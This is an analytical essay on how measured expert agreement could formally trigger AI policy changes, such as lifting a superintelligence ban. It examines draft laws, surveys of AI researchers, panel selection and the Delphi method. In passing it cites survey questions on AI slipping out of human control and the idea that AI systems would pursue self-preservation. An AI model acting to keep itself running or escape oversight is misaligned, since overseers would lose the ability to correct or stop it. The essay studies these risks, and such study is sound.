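# Using measured expert consensus as a formal trigger for changing AI policy

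## What a consensus trigger is and who has asked for one

A consensus trigger is a rule that changes policy when measured agreement among named experts on a stated claim crosses a set level. In AI policy, such a rule might impose new duties on developers once enough specialists agree that a system can help someone build a weapon, or lift a ban once enough agree that a technology is safe. The appeal is that legislators who cannot judge the technology themselves could decide in advance what to do and let experts determine when to do it.

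The best-known demand for something like a consensus trigger is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. The statement's signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: strong support from the public, and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

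Nobody could apply the consensus condition as it stands. "Scientific" might include every machine-learning researcher, even those employed by AI companies, or only the specialists who study how to control AI systems. It is also unclear what they would have to agree on. Whether superintelligence "will be done safely" depends on how developers behave as well as on what is technically possible, so a researcher could be sure that a safe method exists and still doubt that anyone would use it. "Broad" could mean 60 per cent or 95 per cent. The signatories also do not name an academy, agency or court to declare that consensus has been reached.

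The statement's promoters describe the condition in different ways. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) describes a prohibition that lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable", which leaves out the scientists and makes safety itself the test. In the same release the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a signatory, calls the statement a proposal "to require adequate safety measures", which is a third test. Some vagueness is understandable in a short open letter, and it probably helped so many different people to sign. Still, a ban could end at three different times depending on which version applied. The underlying idea is popular. In the institute's US poll, 64 per cent said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

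### The seven parts of a working trigger

Turning the phrase into a rule requires seven decisions. The right-hand column below gives examples from an invented law on AI and the security of water supplies.

| Part | What it settles | The invented law |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the experts judge to be true or false | "At least one AI system on public sale can, without expert guidance, break into the control software of a typical water utility" |
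| Panel | Whose answers count | 30 people, drawn by lot from a public list of 120 specialists in industrial security and AI testing, none of them working for an AI developer |
| Elicitation | How the organisers collect the judgements | Each member reads the same file of test results, then privately writes down a probability that the claim is true |
| Agreement statistic | Which number sums up the answers | The share of members who put the probability at 80 per cent or more |
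| Threshold | How high that number must go | Two thirds |
| Legal consequence | What changes, for whom and how soon | Within 14 days, developers must limit their systems' break-in abilities to vetted customers |
| Review or reversal | When a panel answers again, and what undoes the consequence | A fresh panel answers after 12 months, and the limits lapse unless two thirds agree again |

Suppose that 27 of the 30 members reply, and 19 of them give a probability of 80 per cent or more. The threshold in the table is a share "of members", so the result is 19 out of 30, or 63 per cent, which is too low for the trigger to fire. If the drafter had written "of replies", the result would have been 19 out of 27, or 70 per cent, which is enough to put every developer under new limits.

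Suppose the organisers repeat the exercise six months later with better test results, and 22 members put the claim's probability at 80 per cent or higher. The trigger fires, and the limits take effect without a minister having to decide anything. Over the following year the utilities repair their software. When the fresh panel answers, only 12 members think the claim is that likely, and the limits lapse.

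### Tightening and loosening

The water law is a tightening trigger, because expert agreement adds restrictions. A loosening trigger lifts restrictions already in force, and the Statement on Superintelligence describes one. Governments would impose the ban without an expert vote, and scientific consensus would be one of two conditions for lifting it.

The two designs differ in which side prevails when experts are split. Under a two-thirds rule with 30 members, any 11 can block the result. Those 11 keep the AI system on sale under a tightening trigger and off the market under a loosening one. Experts are likely to split where the science is young, so the choice between the two triggers may settle the policy before anyone is surveyed. False and missed triggers also do unequal harm, which affects where to set the threshold.

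### Consensus, probability and evidence

Consensus is about how many experts agree, which is different from how likely the claim is. Two panels of 30 could both give the water claim an average probability of 62 per cent, even if one panel agreed completely and the other was deeply divided. On the first, every member might say 62 per cent. On the second, 19 members might say 95 per cent and 11 might say 5 per cent. Neither panel would fire the trigger, because nobody on the first reaches 80 per cent and only 19 people on the second do.

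Experts can also agree that a disaster is unlikely and still give a government good reason to act, if the disaster is bad enough. Much of the argument about superintelligence is of this kind, which makes loose claims of consensus hard to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, refers to a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals depart from what people want, is a significant threat. Part of its support is a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. That share is too small to meet any ordinary threshold for consensus that the risk is at least one in ten. But someone who puts the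 risk at one in twenty might well call it significant too, so the survey figure cannot settle whether the consensus exists.

Evidence is whatever gives a person reason to believe the claim, such as a test result or a real incident. If a tester used a commercial AI system to break into an exact replica of a typical utility's controls, that would come close to proving the water claim, even if 25 of the 30 members had doubted it the day before. If all 30 members relied on one faulty test report, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the report itself. Outsiders who cannot weigh the evidence themselves use expert agreement as a stand-in for it, which is sensible only to the extent that the experts did weigh it.

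### Why signatures do not measure consensus

Open letters are the most visible sign of expert opinion on AI, but they don't measure it. The Future of Life Institute displays 71,390 signatures under its statement, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and many members of the public. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded in Hardin's release that "experts want to ban it". Some eminent experts plainly do, but the institute doesn't report how many people it asked or how many declined, so the signatures don't show what share of experts agree. A petition also doesn't count opponents, so its total can rise even while opinion in the field moves against it.

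*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a harder case because its signatories come from a defined group. It was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced systems. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. Their request has weight because they know the technology closely and many of them stand to lose money if it slows down.

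The number of signatures does not give a percentage, because the organisers did not publish how many people they put the text to. If it was 1,500, to take a made-up figure, 78 per cent signed, but if it was 15,000, only 8 per cent did. Even the companies' total headcount would not show how many employees agreed, since those who did not sign may have disagreed, missed the email, or worried about what a manager would think.

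Another difficulty is that people who sign the same request may disagree widely about the danger behind it. In the comments beneath the statement, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish common knowledge about a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that he signed because he believes the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must slow down to survive. A panel organiser would have asked about the request and the danger separately.

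Signatures do show a minimum level of support. At least 1,171 people inside these companies signed that request, so the worry is not confined to outside critics. The Future of Life Institute claims little more for its own list, which it presents as a way to make opposition to a rush towards superintelligence common knowledge.

### What drafters have written

Three groups have gone further than an open letter and drafted rules for stopping superintelligence. Only one of them tentatively suggests that expert consensus should play a part in ending the restrictions.

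Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Their proposed treaty has the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids training any AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence. The halt might last decades. The conditions for lifting it "may include" four things:

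- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems
- "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", ASI being artificial superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution

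The drafters leave the details open to debate. They do not specify a panel or a threshold, and they do not make the consensus binding on the Executive Council that would govern the treaty. As written, the consensus is something for the council's first members, the United States and China, to consider.

If the drafters are right about alignment, the consensus would also be hard to reach. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when humanity could not recover from a failure. During the halt, researchers could build a track record for their methods only on weaker systems. Experts would then have to agree that methods proven on those systems would also work on superintelligence, which is the step the drafters think is most likely to go wrong.

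In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a ban on artificial superintelligence with no end date. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September 2026, sets no condition for lifting the ban, but it provides for an advisory board of AI experts to give a new federal agency independent scientific and technical advice. The full bill followed on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the board would advise, while the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules and give final approval before any public deployment. European law gives its scientific panel on AI a stronger role, because the panel can send regulators formal alerts about risky models.

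The bill contains a rule for loosening its restrictions, but that rule doesn't depend on consensus. Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. An official could check both conditions without asking any scientist whether advanced AI had become safe.

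The definition of superintelligence seems to have changed between the two documents. The early summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Stan describes the full text as covering systems that beat human performance in most of them. A system that only matched human performance would meet the first definition but might not meet the second, so a panel judging whether it was superintelligent could reach opposite answers depending on the wording.

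"Permanent" in a statute means until a later Congress repeals it. Sanders made that explicit in an earlier bill, introduced in March 2026, that would impose a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" it, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Lawmakers may consult scientists before voting on such a law, but no level of scientific agreement obliges them to vote. The superintelligence bill had no number when Roll Call reported on it, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

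The British proposal began with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has no clause for lifting the ban, but it does use expert judgement in restricting work that improves certain "precursor skills", including hacking and manipulating people. An improvement counts as "material" if "a person with relevant expertise" in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time.

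This resembles the reasonable person of ordinary negligence law, an imagined figure whose opinion a court works out for itself, without a panel or a count. That is quick and cheap, and it works well enough when specialists agree, but the wording gives little help when they don't. Read literally, "a person" might mean that one qualified expert is enough, even if 29 others disagree. A court might instead ask what a typical expert would think, and would then need a way to find out. The answer could matter a great deal because, once an improvement is material, the draft presumes that the developer's work carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence. A developer who recklessly disregards such a risk commits an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

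In an emergency, ControlAI's proposal would let the Home Secretary order a developer to stop work for up to six months without any expert's agreement. The Home Secretary would need a reasonable belief that a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security. The order would have to state the evidence behind it, and each renewal would require a new review and a statement of reasons to Parliament.

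## Choosing the experts and wording the question

Whoever drafts a consensus trigger has to choose a panel and write a question before anyone votes, and either choice can determine the result. For example, the headline figures from four surveys of AI specialists on catastrophic risk range from 3 per cent to 33 per cent, but they are percentages of quite different things.

### Four surveys about catastrophe

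The most widely quoted survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. The answers date from autumn 2023 and are out of date as forecasts, but they remain useful because the team tested several wordings. In the group's *FAQ* on its methods, project leader Katja Grace puts the response rate at 15 per cent of roughly 20,000 people contacted. The group ran another round in 2024, and the FAQ lists the results as "coming soon".

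*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, run from University College London (UCL) in summer 2024. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies. Their stated response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, while the replies they analysed come to 4.3 per cent of those invited. They asked people to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to give probabilities.

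Two surveys from 2026 went to much smaller groups. In February the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to publication. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) reports a survey, conducted between April and July, of 111 practitioners in fields such as intelligence, cybersecurity and military planning. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran that survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which also organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

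| Who answered | How the organisers found them | What they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI authors, autumn 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Email to about 20,000 authors at six venues | The probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the version |
| 4,260 AI authors, summer 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | Email to 99,516 authors | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
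| 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Attendance at one summit | The probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | Median of 25% |
| 111 national security practitioners, April to July 2026 (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | Experience in security work; 87% had served in the US government | The probability that AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median of 33% |

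The two surveys of AI authors are compatible, although they look contradictory. A researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that long-term danger receives. That figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is.

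The 3 per cent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes doing most of the sorting by hand, and mentions a larger group, with 4 per cent of the answers, who worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Merging the two categories would give up to 7 per cent, or somewhat less if some answers were in both, which the sorting rules allowed.

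The summit question was close to the 2023 one, but the median answer was at least twice as high as for any version of the 2023 question, and five times as high as for most. Events between the two surveys may explain part of the gap. Selection probably explains much more, because people rarely attend a summit on existential security unless they think the danger is serious. Their answers are decent evidence of what that community believes. But if a law made the same 59 people its panel of "leading AI experts", the choice of panel would determine the result.

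The security practitioners gave the highest figure of all, but it was for losing control of AI, which need not kill anyone. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a summary of the same survey, only 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as at least ten million deaths, by 2050. Many respondents must therefore think humans could lose control of AI without deaths on that scale.

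The summary also misstates the first result as "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years". In the full report, 33 per cent is the median probability, and 87 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more. An official who read only the summary would think that a third of the panel was worried.

### How much the wording can change

Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so when their answers differ widely, the likely cause is the difference between the versions.

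One group of survey respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 2016 and 2022 rounds also showed a gap of more than sixty years.

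The team does not know the cause. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have shifted their expectations. Some may also have imagined employers actually replacing everyone, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

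Even the format of the answer changed the forecasts. Some respondents saw a fixed probability, such as 50 per cent, and supplied the number of years, while others saw a fixed number of years and supplied the probability. On the question about tasks, the first format put even odds 17 years away and the second put them 34 years away. Suppose a law in 2023 had imposed new duties on developers if a panel gave even odds of machines outperforming people at everything by 2050. The duties would have applied under the first format but not the second.

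Results varied less between versions of the extinction question, but they fell on both sides of 50 per cent. The lowest was the 38 per cent that MIRI's treaty drafters cite from this survey. On another version, where the median answer was 10 per cent, 51.4 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only that version would have triggered a rule that required a simple majority.

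Pre-testing helps to some extent. The AI Impacts team had test respondents explain aloud what they thought each question meant, which catches misunderstandings but cannot establish which of two clear wordings is right. A drafter could instead require the panel to reach the threshold on each of two or three wordings, but the policy would then fail to trigger more often when it should.

The wording can also be too precise. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that automates AI research, and asked whether governments should set "red lines", limits that prompt a strong response once an AI system crosses them. One forecasting researcher objected that a more concrete line becomes "more decoupled" from the danger that prompted it. The invented water law has this weakness. Its claim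 about a typical utility is easy to test, but a system that can't break into one might still break into hospitals.

Questions about slowing AI down are harder still to use. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Slowing and stopping are different policies, so a government would need the figure for each, along with the sample, the response rate and the exact question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts the related question of when anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Some 42 per cent chose "eventually, but not soon" and 7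 per cent chose "never", a total of 49 per cent.

The figures of 49 per cent in one survey and more than half in another are weak evidence of a trend, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who wants AGI to come later may be happy with the current pace of work on lesser systems. Both questions also ask what people should do, so the answers mix judgements about the technology with the respondents' values. A panel is better placed to judge whether a factual claim is true, and legislators can set out in the law what follows from it.

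### People who refuse the question

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers the Berkeley group invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully before giving a number. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

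Grace replies in the magazine that at least one survey should establish whether AI researchers see an existential risk. Her longer defence in the AI Impacts FAQ mostly addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Most importantly, people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. This is good evidence that the headline figure was not produced by people who were already worried about AI.

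It answers Dietterich less well, because he objects to the premise of the questions. Someone who has barely thought about a subject may be more likely than others to take a number from a question's wording. His refusal is also an example of the opposite bias, in which sceptics decline to take part. Grace knows of a few such refusals and mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might account for about a tenth of non-respondents, though she doubts the true share is that high.

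Non-respondents were 85 per cent of the people contacted, so if a tenth of them refused, the refusers would be 8.5 per cent of the whole group. If they would all have put the risk near zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, the median for the whole group would be at about the 45th percentile of the answers given. Grace reports that on one of the two kinds of extinction question the 45th percentile is also 5 per cent, so the median would not change.

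The same correction matters more for a threshold. On the version where 51.4 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance, it lowers the share to 47 per cent, which is no longer a majority. When the share of experts is close to the threshold, a trigger based on that share needs a much higher response rate than a survey that reports a median.

Other gaps in the sample are harder to correct. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the six venues left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work, and she suspects that surveys of this kind attract junior people who get less email. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, according to AI Impacts, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied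 in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often but gave higher estimates of the risk, so the survey's biases don't all push its results in the same direction.

### Which expertise counts

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". AI researchers may also know little about the arguments they are judging. Field asked 111 experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the basic AI safety argument that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of the idea, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well and 63 per cent had at most heard of it.

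Participants who were least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least concerned about AI risk. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But the general pattern is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.

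Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. But scepticism could equally be the cause, since a researcher who finds the danger far-fetched has little reason to read about it. Field also had participants read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics only lack information.

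The most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, and participants who knew more about Markov random fields, a specialised statistical tool, were somewhat more likely to think that AGI is too far away to worry about. Anyone who discounts the sceptics' views because they are unfamiliar with safety theory should therefore also give less weight to the views of the most concerned participants.

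In interviews by Field and colleagues in August and September 2025, researchers at frontier AI companies mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research. Academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas could overcome, and were more sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace.

Each group had reasons to trust its own judgment. People in the companies had repeatedly seen confident predictions of failure turn out wrong, and academics remembered decades of broken promises about AI. Each group also has a built-in bias. Believers in AI tend to join the companies, which need to impress investors. Universities reward criticism, and one PhD student said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion there risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

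The divide would probably exist whichever group was right, so it can't show which one is. The sample could not settle the matter either. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, the team did not choose them at random, and it says it makes no finding about consensus. Dated predictions that somebody later checks would be better evidence of whose judgement to trust, so a panel might include people with a good forecasting record.

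A sensible drafter would match the panel to the claim. A panel on the water claim needs people who know industrial control systems and people who test AI. No profession obviously covers claims about human extinction, so almost any panel on them will leave out somebody with a fair case for being included.

### Ways to build a panel

Sampling at random from a list of published authors is the most transparent method, because anyone can check the list and repeat the draw. The bias comes from who is on the list and who replies. O'Donovan and colleagues drew on an online archive of papers partly because company researchers use it, yet 77 per cent of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the questionnaire was only in English. A publication list also gives a student with one paper on image recognition the same chance of being selected as someone who has spent ten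 years testing dangerous systems.

Nomination finds people their peers respect, including some who rarely publish. It also tends to follow friendships, so an organiser who starts with a few like-minded friends may well end up with a large panel that thinks alike. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, but ten of the 25 interviewees still came through personal recommendation or the research team's professional contacts.

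Quotas reserve seats for each field, which protects small specialisms. Only ten respondents to Field's survey identified themselves as AI safety researchers, so one person's change of mind would move that group's result by ten percentage points, compared with 2.5 points under a quota of 40. But somebody has to decide which fields get seats and how many, and lobbyists who understand how this affects the result will focus on the allocation more than on the vote.

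A government can appoint a panel quickly and, after security checks, give its members access to secret test results. But ministers might choose people whose opinions they already know, or a new government might replace the members.

Mixed methods can reduce some of these biases. The water law draws the final panel by lot from a public list, which prevents anyone from hand-picking the members. The draw doesn't correct a biased list, so the law would also need to specify who compiles the list and how an excluded specialist can appeal.

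### Should people with a financial interest vote?

The water law keeps employees of AI developers off the panel. The argument for excluding them is that their salaries and shares may depend on the answer. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in the UCL survey, 25 per cent of respondents in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data, compared with 20 per cent of the British public. Academics sided with the public and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from creators. The gap between industry and the public is small, and industry researchers may have honest reasons for their opinion, but it is in the direction we would expect if self-interest influenced their answers.

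The direction of an employee's bias is harder to guess on dangerous capabilities. A company facing restrictions has a reason to understate its system's abilities, but sceptics among the interviewees pointed out that a company seeking investors has a reason to overstate them. An employee on the panel might therefore make a tightening trigger more or less likely to be met, depending on which pressure is stronger that year.

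The best argument against excluding these employees is that they often know the most. Many of the interviewees expected companies to keep their most capable research systems for internal use, in which case outsiders would be judging systems they had never used. Employees also don't always follow their financial interest, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* showed.

Outsiders have interests too. One company researcher said that academics avoid the subject of AGI for fear of losing funding. Campaign groups and safety organisations attract donations partly because people believe the danger is real. Critics of the 2023 survey emphasised that its organisers received funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that money for such work is easy to find, so her team has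 little reason to please any particular funder. Excluding everyone with something to gain or lose would leave a very small panel.

A reasonable compromise is to let company staff present evidence and answer questions but not vote. That keeps most of their knowledge available, although the voting members would still depend on the companies to volunteer inconvenient facts. Where a law allows staff to vote, the organisers could publish the result with and without their votes. If both results meet the trigger's threshold, the argument about the staff's motives hardly matters.

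### The same votes, two results

If company researchers vote, the law also has to settle how much their votes count. Suppose a panel has 40 researchers from AI laboratories and 160 academics, and the law sets a threshold of 60 per cent. Suppose also that 32 of the laboratory researchers (80 per cent) and 80 of the academics (50 per cent) agree that a certain AI system can carry out dangerous biological research without help.

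Counting every person equally gives 112 out of 200, or 56 per cent, which does not set off the trigger. Counting the two groups equally gives the average of 80 and 50 per cent, or 65 per cent, which sets it off even though everyone's answers are the same.

Agreement reaches the 60 per cent threshold when the laboratory group carries a third of the total weight, since a third of 80 plus two thirds of 50 is 60. In the simple headcount the group carries only a fifth. An organiser could raise that to a third without changing the formula, by recruiting 40 more laboratory researchers with the same spread of opinion. The panel would then have 240 members, of whom 144, or exactly 60 per cent, agree.

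A headcount gives the most influence to whichever profession has more people on the panel, and academics may hold 160 seats only because they were easier to recruit. Equal weight for each group makes one laboratory researcher count as much as four academics, which needs some justification, such as the laboratory researchers having better access to the system in question. The drafter has to choose between the two methods before the vote, because afterwards everyone will know which one produces the answer they want.

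## The Delphi method and what its agreement shows

Once the organisers have a panel and a question, they could ask each member once in private, as the water law does, or bring everyone together for a discussion. The Delphi method falls between the two. Members answer the same questions several times, anonymously, and before each new round they see the group's earlier answers and the reasons for them.

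### How a study runs

If the organisers of the water law's panel switched to Delphi, the first round would follow the existing procedure, except that each member would also give a short written reason. Some Delphi studies start with a looser round in which the experts suggest topics for the later questionnaires.

The organisers then send everyone a summary. It might show a median of 70 per cent, with the middle half of the answers running from 50 to 85, followed by the members' anonymous reasons. One reason might be that the testers used outdated control software, which only one member had noticed. In the second round everyone can keep or change their answer. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which people outside the middle half have to defend their answer or reconsider it. That brings out the minority's arguments, but it also makes staying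 in the minority more work than joining the majority.

The rounds end after a fixed number or when the answers stop changing. An organiser who could stop as soon as agreement reached the threshold would have several chances to activate the trigger, so a law should fix the stopping rule in advance. The final report gives the last round's answers, the main reasons for them and the number of people who dropped out. Dropouts can raise agreement without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of 30 members accept the claim and six of the dissenters then leave, agreement rises from 67 to 83 per cent.

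Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one, and lets the famous one correct a mistake without embarrassment. Feedback spreads information that only some members had and clears up disagreements caused by interpreting a term differently. The risk is that members move towards the median simply because it is the median.

### Bombs and almanacs

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial with seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, the experts estimated how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American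 munitions output to a quarter of its existing level. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* reports that their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000 and their final answers from 167 to 360. The highest estimate therefore fell from a hundred times the lowest to about twice the lowest.

The trial showed that repeated questioning brings estimates together, which *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports as the usual pattern. But because nobody could check the answer, the trial could not show that the true number was near 167 or 360.

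To test accuracy, RAND researchers asked questions with known answers, drawn from the sort of facts found in almanacs. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments with 14 groups, which produced about 13,000 answers. Face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate more often than it improved them. Dalkey found that with anonymous feedback, the median moved towards the truth more often than not, though a group could still settle on a worse answer than it began with. Dalkey also separates these questions from ones that nobody can check, and most disputed claims about advanced AI are of the second kind.

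The fiercest criticism also came from RAND. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and concluded that they produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He found that many questions were vague, that panels gave snap judgements on complicated issues, and that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from experts'. Above all, the organisers rarely compared the results with anything outside the panel. Sackman wanted governments and companies to stop using the ordinary form of Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked, though he conceded that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong.

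One reply is that critics expect too much of Delphi. *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a way to make the best use of what experts already know when a problem has no adequate data or exact method of analysis. This is a fair defence of Delphi as an aid to planning, but a weaker one for a consensus trigger, because people would have to obey the result.

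*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experimental studies that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. Delphi groups beat a simple statistical combination of answers people gave separately in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

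These results count against Sackman's advice to abandon the method, but they are less reassuring than the score suggests. The typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original design in important ways, including how expert the members are and what feedback they receive. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions. It is therefore hard to tell which part of the procedure improves accuracy. A drafter has good reason to prefer Delphi to an ordinary committee meeting, but no basis for saying how often a panel in 90 per cent agreement will be right.

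A well-run Delphi can show that informed people hold a view and still hold it after reading the arguments against it, which is more than a petition or a single survey can show. The view may still be wrong, since people can share a mistake and find each other's reasons for it persuasive.

### What researchers count as consensus

Whether a panel agrees depends on how agreement is defined, and many researchers don't define it. Diamond, Grant and colleagues (2014) took a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. About 98 of them set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of such reviews, covers what is evidently the same sample and reports that 88.9 per cent of the definitions were set in advance, which works out at 64 of the 72. More than a third of the studies therefore had no definition before the researchers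 started collecting answers, so they could choose one that suited the results.

The same sample also contained 11 statistical definitions of consensus. The most common kind, used in about 25 studies, was the percentage of experts who agree. In another review that the overview covers, the percentage required for consensus ranged from 20% to 100%.

*Global expert consensus on the importance of secondary stroke prevention*, a medical Delphi study, adopted a 75 per cent threshold for its own panel because that was the median in a sample of earlier studies. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a later review of 287 studies that all stated a definition of consensus, found that most relied on percentage agreement, usually with a cut-off of 70, 75 or 80 per cent. These cut-offs are conventions, and nobody derived them from the consequences of being wrong.

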